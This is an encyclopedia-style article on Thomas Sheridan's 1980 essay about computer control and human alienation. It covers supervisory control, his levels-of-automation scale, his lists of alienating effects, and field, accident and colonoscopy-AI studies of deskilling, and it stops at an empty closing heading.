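# Thomas B. Sheridan's 1980 article "Computer Control and Human Alienation"

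## Sheridan, supervisory control and the setting of the article

"Computer Control and Human Alienation" is an article by Thomas B. Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), about what happens to people when a computer comes between them and the work they control. It appeared in the October 1980 issue of *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine (pages 61–73). Sheridan worked in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together and designs machines to suit people. The term "alienation" comes from the sociology of work, where it was used long before Sheridan's article.

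Sheridan was born in Cincinnati in 1929 and studied at Purdue and the University of California, Los Angeles. He took a doctorate at MIT in 1959 with a thesis on the dynamics of human operators, the engineering term for people who run machines, and stayed at MIT for most of his career. When the article came out, he was professor of mechanical engineering. In 1984 he became professor of engineering and applied psychology. He was also president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society and a private pilot.

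The article is hard to find. Reference lists record it, but its text does not seem to be available online, so any account of its argument has to rely on what Sheridan wrote later. The most direct source is Sheridan (2014), *Automation as alien*, an essay for the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*. In a short summary there, written 34 years after the article, he recalled that he had described several ways in which automation by computer "has alienated its users": people often cannot tell how the machine works or why it acts as it does, and so they never fully trust it.

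Two other texts go into more detail about alienation, though neither mentions the 1980 article. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) gives the word six meanings. Despite its date, Sheridan must have written it in the late 1980s, because its history stops at 1985 and it refers to the shooting down of an airliner over the Persian Gulf in 1988. *Automation*, an undated statement by Sheridan on the website of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists twelve items. Any given item in these lists may or may not have appeared in the 1980 article.

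### Supervisory control

Much of Sheridan's work, before and after 1980, concerns supervisory control, an arrangement in which a person sets goals for a computer, watches it and sometimes intervenes, while the computer controls the process directly. The name comes from an analogy with an office or a shop floor, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a National Research Council workshop. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

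Supervisory control was plainly needed in remote manipulation, where a person works a mechanical arm on the seabed or in space. If the arm drops something, a distant operator may react too late, but a computer connected to the arm can react at once. In the late 1970s Sheridan's laboratory was developing such a system, and one of its worked examples was taking a nut off a bolt.

The operator steers the arm to the nut and presses a button to record the position. Other buttons add a grip of a chosen force, a half turn and an outward pull. If the arm meets more than a set resistance as it pulls, the nut must still be on its thread, so the program backs the arm up, opens the jaws and repeats the turn. Otherwise, the nut is free and the program stops. A second routine carries the nut to a box. Once the operator has saved the two routines together, a single button runs the whole job, and the operator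 can interrupt it at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing stop.

From the button press to the end of the job, the computer steers the arm on its own. It repeatedly measures the resistance, compares it with the threshold and acts on the result. Engineers call this closing the loop, and Sheridan and Hennessy used it to define supervisory control in the strict sense. They also allowed a looser sense, in which the computer only processes data for a display, or expands a command into detailed actions without checking their effect. Because the operator sees and acts through the computer in both cases, he or she may not know which is going on.

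In the undated statement, Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning. In a nuclear power plant, for example, the operators plan before a start-up what the automatic controllers will handle and when to shut the plant down. They program that plan into the computer, partly as set points, the values at which the controllers are to hold a temperature or a pressure. While the plant runs, they monitor it and adjust the set points slightly. When a reading goes wrong, they diagnose the cause. If necessary, they intervene by breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task, start another or act by hand. Afterwards they learn from the episode and plan better. Sheridan and Hennessy listed five functions, without diagnosis as a separate item, and added that supervisors make small adjustments at very short intervals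 but feed lessons back into plans only at long ones.

In an extreme emergency, electronic safeguards respond first by inserting boron rods and injecting coolant at high pressure. The operators take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy justified leaving these tasks to people by noting that engineers at the time thought a human supervisor far better than any computer in nonroutine situations, in part because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for such situations.

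The person still plans the work and handles problems, but gives up most of the tasks in between. The 1984 report describes the remaining work as "intermittent more than continuous, cognitive more than perceptual-motor". One supervisor may also oversee many automatic controllers at once, and cannot be aware of everything that happens in them. According to the report, this separation is efficient in normal operation but makes it very hard to tell what state the system is in when something fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a related problem in which a designer may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, yet still count on them to take over in abnormal conditions.

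### Levels of automation

Sheridan's best-known contribution is a scale of how much of a task a person hands over to a computer. He and William Verplank, one of his doctoral students, introduced it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles and their arms. The scale had ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer acting on its own. Sheridan continued to revise it, using six levels in the late 1980s and nine in 2014. The table follows the 2014 version, with a column added for what the person still does.

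| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The whole task |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task | Choosing a way and carrying it out |
| 3 | Ranks those ways | Choosing, with a ranking in view, and carrying it out |
| 4 | Recommends one way | Accepting or rejecting it, and carrying out the task |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Saying yes or no |
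| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in a limited time | Saying no in time |
| 7 | Chooses, acts and always reports | Finding out afterwards |
| 8 | Chooses, acts and reports if asked | Knowing when to ask |
| 9 | Chooses, acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

The six-step version includes a case missing from this one, in which the machine acts and tells the person only if it decides the person should be told. Adding that case between the last two rows brings the total back to ten.

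The steps are not equal in size. From level 1 to level 4 the computer at most advises, and a person carries out the action. At level 5 the computer carries it out, but only if the person approves. The step to level 6 is larger than it looks, because an operator who is busy with something else blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. From level 7 upwards the person can only respond to an action, not prevent it, and from level 8 may not hear of it at all. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as the levels rise. Someone who approved an action can fairly answer for it, but it is much less clear how far operators are responsible for an action they had only a few seconds to veto or never heard about.

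Different parts of one industry can be at different levels on the scale. In 2014 Sheridan observed that aircraft had used autopilots and flight management systems for many years, but air traffic controllers' workstations were not yet automated to that degree. Controllers were getting decision aids at levels 2 to 5.

Because the scale is one-dimensional, every gain for the computer counts as a loss for the person, and a system gets one number even if it automates some functions fully and others hardly at all. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, partly addressed these limits by asking separately which functions to automate and how far to automate each. They took the choice seriously because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", a concern close to that of the 1980 article.

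### Plants and cockpits around 1980

By the time Sheridan wrote, supervisory control was in use outside the laboratory. He dated automation as a whole from the 1940s and said inexpensive computers had advanced it in the 1960s and 1970s. Science for the People's 1981 opinion piece *Where Is Automation in Manufacturing Headed?* said that automation had meant a few scattered workstations ten years earlier, but that large manufacturers had since replaced much of their old machinery, mostly with machine tools under numerical or computer control. It linked the new tools to layoffs, transfers and changes in the skills that jobs required.

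In aviation, the complaint was about boredom rather than job loss. Zuboff (1981) opened a working paper at MIT's Sloan School of Management, eight months after Sheridan's article, with a sketch of an airline pilot whose job had become watching a set of computer controls. On a good flight the pilot has nothing to do, and is bored and angry about it.

Worry about computers was common enough by then to be treated with some irony. Stevens (1979), in *The Role of the Microcomputer in the Demise of Western Civilization*, a paper for a computing congress in the same month as Sheridan's article, remarked that every revolutionary technology had brought out prophets of doom, all of them wrong so far. *Technology, Freedom and Individual Autonomy* (1979), in a newsletter on science and technology, doubted the optimists instead. It listed among the claims that enthusiasts presented as self-evident that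 technology is a neutral tool and that it enlarges personal freedom.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a relief valve that had stuck open, and part of the core melted. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, no instrument showed the level of coolant in the reactor, and the operators believed that the valve was closed and the water level was too high. The automation had worked correctly, but the operators discounted readings that conflicted with these beliefs and overrode an emergency pump. Reason's *Who Caused Three Mile Island?* adds that cardboard tags hanging from out-of-service indicators hid other parts of the control panel.

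The Three Mile Island accident turned attention to the people in control rooms. Sheridan wrote, with some sarcasm, that the nuclear power industry then "suddenly 'discovered' human factors". In October 1980, the month of his article, the National Research Council set up a Committee on Human Factors, which Sheridan later chaired. The military research offices had asked for the committee, so the accident is unlikely to have been the only cause. Sheridan's later texts do not tie the article to the accident either. The evidence shows only that the article came out eighteen months afterwards, when readers had good reason to care about the subject.

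### "Alienation" before Sheridan

In manuscripts of 1844, Karl Marx described alienation as an effect of wage labour. He argued that because someone else owns what workers make and controls how they make it, they lose touch with their own capacity for free and creative activity, and with one another. On this view the cause is ownership, so better-designed controls would not remove it. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) applied this analysis to automation, arguing that managers use new machinery to take the planning of work away from those who do it. The book popularised the idea of deskilling, in which workers lose a skill, or no longer need it, because a machine now does the part of the job that used it.

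The American sociologist Robert Blauner made alienation measurable by survey. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), he divided it into powerlessness, meaninglessness, isolation and self-estrangement, and compared workers in printing, textiles, car manufacture and chemicals. He found little alienation among craft printers, the most on the car assembly line, and less in the automated chemical plant, where workers monitored a continuous process and were responsible for it. In his findings, alienation rises and then falls as technology advances, an inverted U that later researchers tested.

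The chemical operators Blauner described were doing something very close to supervisory control. He counted them among the fortunate because he thought automation had given back the responsibility and the view of the whole process that the assembly line had taken away. Sheridan, by contrast, saw alienation beginning among people in much the same position.

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "alienation". Blauner compared the operator with an assembly-line worker, while Sheridan, in his text of the late 1980s, compared the operator with the same person at an earlier time, in direct contact with the work. Sheridan also applied the word to people the sociologists had not considered, such as airline pilots. He looked for the trouble mainly in how users and computers interact: whether the user can follow what the computer is doing, how far to trust it, and who is responsible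 for the result. In 2014 he called automation itself "an alien being". His use of the word does not involve ownership, but it keeps some of the older meaning, since his undated list includes unemployment and the loss of workers' control to management.

In Sheridan's own profession, the International Federation of Automatic Control had one group that modelled the human operator mathematically, as one more element of the system, and another that campaigned for better working lives. He reported that the two groups had had "rather interesting conversations" and agreed that both viewpoints were essential but very difficult to combine.

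## The argument and its list of alienating effects

Sheridan explained alienation most fully in the paper of the late 1980s. It is about telerobots, machines that do tasks at a distance, partly on their own, under a human supervisor. Sheridan expected telerobots to keep people out of dangerous places and to give them more reach, force, speed and precision. He also expected the machines to alienate the people who worked with them. He called this a dilemma between using new technology and preventing worker alienation, and summed it up as "how to retain human responsibility".

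Sheridan's lists seem to rest on a simple argument: workers got much of their skill, understanding of the process and sense of responsibility for it from the sensing and acting that the computer takes over, so all three weaken unless something else supplies them. Sheridan added that artificial intelligence researchers were already working on automating the supervisor's planning, so the last human task might be to decide what is good and what is not. A supervisor who stopped feeling responsible would then be giving up the only task left.

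### Three versions of the list

The twelve-item statement, *Automation*, is undated, but Hancock lists it as Sheridan's 1991 address in *The Human Face of Technology* (2005), a collection of presidential addresses to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Hancock calls the text "notes" and explains that some contributors revised their addresses from notes, so some of the wording may be later than 1991. The text does read like notes, because one sentence lists all twelve kinds of alienation without explaining any of them, and an editor's query about a repeated phrase remains in the middle of it.

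The table sets the two lists beside what Sheridan recalled in 2014 about his 1980 article.

| Effect | Late 1980s paper | 1991 address | 2014 recollection of the 1980 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the task | Physical | Physical and temporal | – |
| Deskilling | Yes, with loss of identity | Yes | – |
| Mystification | Yes, with anxiety | Yes, with technological illiteracy | Users often do not understand how the machine works or why it acts |
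| Misplaced trust | – | Yes | Users do not quite trust it, yet sometimes expect too much |
| Dependence and inferiority | Yes | Intimidation by the computer's power | – |
| Sense of enslavement | Yes | Yes | – |
| Abandonment of responsibility | Yes | Yes, with diffusion of responsibility | – |
| Erratic mental workload | – | Yes | – |
| Sense of not being productive | – | Yes | – |
| Centralised management, loss of worker control | – | Yes | – |
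| Isolation from other people | – | Yes | – |
| Actual or threatened unemployment | – | Yes | – |

In the 2014 essay, Sheridan clearly attributes only two effects to the 1980 article: failure to understand the machine and lack of trust in it. He mentions excessive expectations in the next sentence, but there he may be giving his opinion as of 2014 rather than recalling the article.

The paper of the late 1980s describes one operator and one machine. The 1991 list adds the employer and the other workers, and Sheridan kept this wider view in his books. His 1992 book, *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control*, has a chapter on social implications. *Social Implications*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides that cites the book, gives a very similar list for the individual worker and a second list for society that includes privacy, natural resources, telerobotic spies and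 smart weapons. The slides also draw on other authors, so they are only a rough guide to what Sheridan wrote. According to Andrew (2003), in a *Book Review* in *Kybernetes*, the last part of Sheridan's 2002 book, *Humans and Automation*, treats alienation as a topic for research, alongside misplaced trust, misplaced distrust and the loss of dignity in becoming a "button-pusher".

### How the effects arise

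Sheridan said little about how one effect leads to another. In the late 1980s he named three links: a change of functions may lead to deskilling and a loss of identity, not understanding the machine makes the operator anxious, and dependence on it makes the operator feel inferior. To illustrate how the other effects might be linked, suppose a woman has run part of a chemical plant for fifteen years by walking the floor and turning the valves herself. Her employer then installs a computer to work the valves and moves her to a control room.

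The first effect is separation. The operator no longer hears a pump labouring or feels a pipe running hot, and knows only what the designers chose to measure and display. The 1991 list adds separation in time, which Sheridan did not explain. It presumably means the delay between giving an instruction and seeing its result, as when the operator enters a set point in the morning and the computer acts on it in the afternoon.

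The operator also loses practice. Her colleagues knew her as the person who could start the plant on a cold morning. Now that the computer does the start-up, she loses that skill and some of her standing. Sheridan wrote only that new functions "may" lead to deskilling, and he was right to be cautious, because new work can also bring new skills. She might become good at planning and diagnosis. Losing the old skill matters most if she will need it again, as she would if the computer failed during a start-up.

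Sheridan's operator does not know what the computer is "thinking", by which he meant what it is planning to do next. For example, the computer might cut the flow to a reactor because of a limit in another unit, without showing the reason on her screen. Her separation from the plant makes this worse, since she cannot go and look at the other unit in time. She may override the computer when it is right, or she may stop asking why it acts after it has turned out to be right many times.

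These two reactions help explain an apparent contradiction in the 2014 essay, where users both distrust automation and expect it to have more information than it does. People who cannot see how a machine works cannot tell which situations it can handle, so their trust depends on whatever they last saw it do. In the 1991 address, Sheridan listed seven ingredients of trust: reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, a machine's explanation of its intentions, usefulness and the user's dependence on it. The operator's computer is reliable and useful but does not explain its intentions, so she can judge it only by its record, which comes mostly from ordinary nights and is a poor guide to how it will perform on an unusual one.

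Dependence appears there as a part of trust, although a few years earlier Sheridan had listed it as a source of alienation. It can be both. People depend on lifts without feeling inferior to them, so dependence alone does not explain feeling inferior. Dependence is more likely to hurt when the machine is better at something the person was proud of, as with the operator's cold starts.

The feeling of enslavement has a different cause, which is that the computer sets the pace of the work. Sheridan called the telerobot an electromechanical "slave" to its supervisor, but his operator comes to feel that the roles have been reversed. In the control room, the woman has to get up when an alarm sounds and answer prompts within a set time. She can feel enslaved by this even if the computer has no aims of its own.

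The operator's work also becomes uneven, with long idle stretches followed by a few minutes of far too much to do. Sheridan's 2014 essay describes this difficulty for air traffic controllers whose software would watch for collisions and call them when needed. A controller would have to drop some unrelated task, look at the situation, understand it, decide and speak to the aircraft, perhaps without enough time. In quiet hours, the problem is feeling unproductive. The operator may oversee more output than ever and still feel that she made none of it. Sheridan wanted the word "productivity" to cover workers' own feeling of achievement as well as output per unit of resources.

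By now she has several reasons to disown what the computer does. If it opens the wrong valve, she did not choose the action and could not have predicted it. The 1991 list adds diffusion of responsibility, in which several people share responsibility and nobody feels it. Sheridan's later account of accidents shows why this happens easily. When hardware breaks, investigators can usually find the fault and blame the maker or the maintainer. More often, in his view, the cause is less clear. The software meets a situation that its designers did not plan for, or the people involved slightly misjudge what information it had and what it was doing. The MIT slides add a psychological reason, which they credit to Sarter and Woods. When automation has a great deal of authority and gives little feedback, people may see it as an independent agent with a will of its own.

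Sheridan's phrase "abandon responsibility" suggests a failing in the operator, which may be unfair. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991) write in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors* that to carry responsibility, a person needs the knowledge and skill to master the situation and the authority and freedom to act on it. Deskilling and mystification undermine the knowledge and skill, while central control undermines the authority and freedom. An operator who has lost both may be right to say that the outcome was not up to her.

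Central control, isolation and unemployment arise outside the control room. The computer that shows the operator the state of the plant can also show it to a manager in another city, who can then change the operator's set points. Since one operator can supervise several processes, the firm needs fewer operators, and the one who remains sits alone where four people used to talk and wonders whether she will lose her job next. The firm could have used the same equipment to give the control room more say, so these effects don't follow from the machine alone. The fear of unemployment also reinforces the other effects. A worker who expects redundancies is unlikely to admit that she does not understand the new system, so nobody explains it to her. She then intervenes less and gets less practice, which gives her still more reason not to intervene.

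### Feelings, power and performance

The lists mix different kinds of claims. Anxiety, inferiority, intimidation and the senses of enslavement and uselessness are feelings, which a researcher could study by asking people. Centralised control and unemployment are facts about who makes decisions and who has a job. Deskilling, erratic workload and misplaced trust affect how well the work goes. Responsibility is partly a matter of feeling and partly one of power, since how responsible people feel can differ from how much control they have.

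One of these effects can occur without the others. An operator who completely trusts a faulty controller may be calm and content until an accident happens, so a survey of morale would miss the danger. Another operator may feel enslaved by a system that she is free to switch off. Researchers would therefore need separate evidence on whether computer control makes people unhappy, makes plants unsafe or harms people's dignity.

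Sheridan called all of these effects "alienation", perhaps because he thought they had a common cause in the computer's position between person and work. Using one word can make separate problems look like a single condition that people either have or do not have. His emphasis also varied. Most of the six meanings from the late 1980s concern the operator's experience, while his 2014 essay for pilots and controllers is almost entirely about performance.

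### New technology or worker alienation

Sheridan's dilemma is harder for some alienating effects than for others. It is very hard for separation, because the distance that protects a worker from radiation or deep water also takes away contact with the work, so no design can give the full benefit without the loss. Mystification is easier to avoid, since a better display could have shown the operator why the flow dropped without making her less safe. Centralised control is a management decision, and the same hardware could support decentralised control.

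Sheridan considered an obvious remedy, employing more skilled and better-educated people, but thought it might not be "economically, legally or ethically feasible". He did not give his reasons. Cost was presumably one, and the ethical objection may be that the policy would not help the people who already hold the jobs. If the plant replaced its operator with an engineering graduate, the graduate would be less mystified by the system, but the woman who had held the job would be unemployed.

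Sheridan preferred to educate operators and give them a part in deciding whether to introduce the machines and how to use them afterward. Education mainly addresses mystification and deskilling, while participation addresses power and perhaps the feeling of enslavement, since people may resent a system less if they helped set its terms. Neither would restore workers' contact with the product, and he did not explain what should happen if workers rejected the machines.

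In his 1991 address, Sheridan went further and argued that automation "must be limited" by the education, expectations, creativity and responsibility of its users. He gave no thresholds, so a designer could not tell from the address how much to automate.

The earlier paper explains why creativity matters. Plant operators and managers keep meeting unforeseen problems, which they have to solve partly by trial and error while the plant is running. Sheridan reported that many analysts of industrial accidents thought the operators would have found the trouble themselves if training, procedures and equipment had tolerated small errors. Allowing no deviation prevents some mistakes, but also the experiments by which people learn what is wrong. Sheridan presented this as another dilemma, between reliability and creativity, and did not claim to have solved it.

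By 2014 Sheridan's advice was more practical. He told pilots and controllers to learn the logic by which their automation switches itself on and off, and to complain if the training or manuals didn't make it clear. He said they should also know how to return to manual control and how long that takes. He placed some of the burden on designers, since a system may have too many modes for a busy person to follow. He also asked developers for a clear policy on who has authority and who is responsible.

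Sheridan was wary of a more technical remedy, adaptive automation, which changes its behaviour according to measured conditions. It could take over when a person has too much to do, which would even out the erratic workload. But it would need a quick and reliable measure of workload, and someone would have to decide how long it should wait before taking control. He also wrote that much research had found that taking people out of decisions can leave them complacent and less aware of the situation. Adaptive automation could therefore even out the workload but worsen other effects on his list.

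### How much to automate, and who decides

Soon after the 1980 article, Sheridan raised the question with control engineers in a paper written with Tibor Vámos and Shuhei Aida for the 1981 world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control in Kyoto. The journal *Automatica* republished it in 1983. As Martin and colleagues describe it, the paper asked how to adapt automation to "man, culture and society". It used a scale of "degrees of assistance" that a computer might give a supervisor to consider how far automation should go. Like the levels of automation, the scale turned a general worry into a choice of how much help to accept. Mårtensson and Černetič (2002), in *IFAC 2002 Milestone Report for the area "Social Impact of Automation"*, named the paper as one of two historic papers in their field, along with the one by Martin and colleagues.

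Martin and colleagues took up two questions that a scale of assistance leaves open: who chooses the degree of assistance, and by what standard. They set out eight levels at which automation has effects, from the control system through jobs, firms and societies to the biosphere, and listed the goals and the "actors and 'victims'" at each. A control engineer wants accuracy and reliability. The goals at the level of jobs are satisfaction and labour productivity, and those for a society include employment. Because these goals conflict, Martin and colleagues expected the outcome to come from bargaining rather than calculation. Their scheme makes the items about power on Sheridan's list part of the design problem.

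They also traced the harm to designers' distrust of operators, which Bainbridge had noted but Sheridan's lists leave out. They argued that because designers kept people away from the work, systems that should have supported workers began to dominate them. Workers who had directed their own work became mere machine operators, lost the will and the ability to act responsibly, and finally lost their skills. On this account, computer control does not have to alienate anyone if designers approach their work differently.

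The design they wanted treats people and machines as complements rather than comparing how well each does a task. It requires dialogue between developers and users, and the human and technical sides are developed in parallel. The model was a European project on a flexible assembly cell, whose scheme guided designers through the division of tasks, the content of jobs and the structure of the organisation alongside the hardware and software. This gives Sheridan's call for participation a definite place in the design work, although the employer can still make the final decision.

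Some of their reasoning is weaker. They argued that important decisions must stay with people because a computer can never recognise an object for certain. They based this on a point about context and on Gödel's theorem that any formal system contains propositions it cannot prove. But the theorem, which applies to formal systems rich enough for arithmetic, is about proof and has no bearing on radar or vision. People cannot recognise objects for certain either. Their case for human judgement has to rest on evidence of how well people and machines handle surprises, and that comparison can change as machines improve.

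Sheridan had meanwhile studied the division within his own profession. At the federation's 1984 congress in Budapest, he asked twenty experts from its man-machine and social-effects groups about good working conditions in industry. Martin and colleagues report that the man-machine specialists tended to see variation between people as a nuisance, while the social-effects specialists saw it as an asset. The first group thought of change as something to implement, and the second as something in which workers take part. Sheridan's own proposals combine a scale for dividing tasks, from the man-machine side, with a demand for participation, from the social-effects side.

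Martin and colleagues also applied their two conditions of responsibility to engineers. Most technical schools did not require students to learn about the social effects of automation, so many engineers lacked the knowledge. They often lacked the authority too, since a designer can improve a control panel but cannot stop the employer from exporting it to a country where it will do harm. Martin and colleagues did not excuse engineers on these grounds, and wanted them to write human needs into their specifications and to refuse the work where the harm was plain.

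## What studies of work, accidents and experiments show

Most of the evidence on the effects Sheridan described comes from people who were studying other questions. Some interviewed office and factory workers, some debated Marx's ideas, some investigated crashes, and some were doctors who wondered whether a new device had made them worse at their jobs.

### Offices and a factory

In *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, Zuboff (1981) reported fieldwork in several large organisations where employees had begun working through a computer. Many complained of separation. A linotype operator who used to see each line of type straight away now typed into a terminal and did not know where the letters went. Clerks at a bank branch, whose entries now updated accounts at once, kept writing paper tickets because they wanted something they could touch. A data analyst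 trusted the system so little that she reworked most of its calculations by hand, and her reports took almost twice as long.

The bill collectors in the study lost skill and control together. They had taken pride in knowing their accounts, but the computer chose which account came next and kept the calls short. Its designers had tried to put one veteran manager's knowledge into the program, which also reflected his belief that people no longer want to work. Collectors responded by entering work they had not done, so their managers saw high productivity figures that did not match monthly revenues.

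The collectors faked entries on purpose to win back some control, although their behavior looks like the abandonment of responsibility that Sheridan described. An office worker similarly described letting errors stand in the hope that management would "give us back the jobs". People with more standing could refuse to use a system. Six months after one bank installed a system for routine credit calculations, none of its twenty analysts had used it.

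Zuboff did not report how many people she interviewed, and she had no comparison group. Her paper is good evidence that these reactions occur and of how people explain them, but not of how common they were or whether the same employees had complained as much before the computers came.

For *The Human Side of Robotics* (1983), Argote, Goodman and Schkade interviewed workers before and after a non-union metalworking plant of about 1,000 people installed its first robot. The robot loaded and unloaded two milling machines in a department of 40, and one worker per shift ran all three machines. The researchers interviewed 37 people in the department about two and a half months before the robot started, and 25 of them again about two and a half months after it started.

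Workers became more pessimistic about the robot with experience. The share who thought it made accidents more likely rose from 11% to 29%, and more of them came to think it raised costs and lowered quality. But they also said it reduced fatigue and boring work, and most thought it required greater skills. The three operators also said their job took more skill, the opposite of what Sheridan feared, since they now had to program the robot and watch for trouble between the machines.

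Other effects on Sheridan's list did appear. The operators felt more stress. They also felt isolated, even though they worked in the same place with the same people, because the job took so much concentration that they stopped talking. They compared their own speed with the robot's and concluded that they could never win, although they controlled it, which is close to the inferiority Sheridan described. Even so, they were about as satisfied with most aspects of the job as before.

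The study had only three operators, one robot and a follow-up of a few months, so its findings can't safely be generalised. The operators had volunteered and enjoyed some attention as the first to run a robot, which may have kept their satisfaction up. The findings on accidents, costs and quality are workers' opinions, because Argote and colleagues did not collect company records.

### Surveys and the argument over Marx

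Sociologists tested whether advanced technology alienates workers in general, as Braverman's followers expected, or reduces their alienation, as Blauner had found in the chemical industry. In *The Effect of Technology on Alienation from Work* (1982), Hull, Friedman and Rogers reported findings on blue-collar work that seemed to cast serious doubt on both parts of the Marxist prediction, deskilling and rising alienation.

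Vallas and Yarrow's main objections in *Advanced Technology and Worker Alienation* (1987) were that Hull and colleagues had used job satisfaction to measure alienation in Marx's sense, ignored relations between workers and managers in workplaces that adopted the technology, and treated technology as a force outside society's influence.

The objection about satisfaction is strong against a test of Marx, who thought a contented worker could still be alienated. It is weaker against a test of Sheridan, because several items on his list are feelings, but satisfaction is a crude measure even of those. Argote's operators reported more stress, more isolation and roughly unchanged satisfaction, so a survey of satisfaction alone would have shown almost no effect. The point about managers fits Zuboff's collectors, whose system reflected one manager's low opinion of his staff.

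In *New Technology, Job Content, and Worker Alienation*, Vallas (1988) ran a test on the American communications industry, which was highly automated and was being opened to competition. He combined official statistics on occupations with survey data on what jobs involved. Work in the industry became more skilled overall between 1950 and 1980, but he found signs of deskilling after that. Jobs in more automated workplaces tended to require less autonomy and thought, though the effect differed between occupations.

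Each side could therefore find support in the same industry, but in different decades. The later result is a correlation, and competition may explain part of it, since a firm under pressure to cut costs might both automate and tighten supervision.

### The crash of Asiana 214

Neither interviews nor surveys can show much about what happens in the few minutes when an automated system and its operator misunderstand each other. For that Sheridan turned to an accident. In 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214 struck the seawall at San Francisco airport while landing. The accident report, as Sheridan quotes it, gives this sequence:

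1. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster to reach the correct glide path, and selected an autopilot mode called "flight level change speed".
2. That mode takes the aircraft towards a preselected altitude. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation began a climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally manages engine power, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.
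4. The pilot pitched the nose down and the aircraft descended faster. Neither the pilot flying, the pilot monitoring nor an observer in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.
5. The aircraft lost height and then speed. At 100 feet the crew tried to abandon the landing, but the main landing gear and rear fuselage hit the seawall.

Mystification is the clearest of Sheridan's effects here. The pilot asked for a descent but got a climb, and the pilot's correction switched off automatic airspeed control. Misplaced trust probably followed, since people who believe a machine is managing the speed have less reason to watch it. The report blamed "expectancy, workload, fatigue and automation reliance", so uneven workload may also have played a part.

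The crash is poor evidence for the rest of the list. Nothing in the sequence shows that the pilots had lost their flying skills, and they had hardly abandoned responsibility, since the pilot flying intervened throughout. Diffused responsibility could explain why three people missed the same change, but so could an inconspicuous signal, equally well. Nobody can work out from this crash how often such confusion occurs without knowing how many other crews met the same mode change and caught it.

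### Unaided skill after AI

Colonoscopy allows a more direct test of deskilling because doctors' performance can be measured. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

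In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Once they had introduced AI, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

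The suggested explanation is that doctors come to rely on the AI and are then less motivated, focused and responsible without it, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure any of these. Still, a drop within three months among doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience looks more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. If so, it fits Sheridan's categories of dependence or responsibility as well as it fits deskilling.

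The drop may instead have happened because doctors were busier and looked less carefully. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres did almost twice as many of these examinations in the second period. The AI-assisted results also suggest that something else had changed. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of those examinations, below their unaided rate before the AI arrived. That difference could be chance, but it would be odd if the AI's help were the only change. Budzyń and colleagues interpreted the figures differently, suggesting that earlier trials had exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom exposure to AI had already made worse.

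Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the effect in Norway. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from their starting rate.

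Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may occur while doctors alternate between working with and without AI, then disappear some time after the AI is removed. But their results have other possible explanations. The study left out the smallest polyps, where a drop in skill might show first. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice over about two years, which could hide a loss. The AI did not help the experienced doctors at all, so they may never have relied on it.

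A Japanese study makes the temporary explanation harder to accept. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years while they worked both with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors had. In 4,712 matched examinations, unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at it improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

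Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, were less reassured. Doctors in the Japanese study had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and Henry and East suspected that the AI drew attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, large enough to see without AI. They thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation.

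Sánchez (2026) reviews AI and clinical reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and considers the Polish study's design too limited to show how large or lasting the harm is. That assessment is fair and perhaps generous, since the nine studies the review appraised in detail did not include the Norwegian or Japanese study.

### Delegation and responsibility

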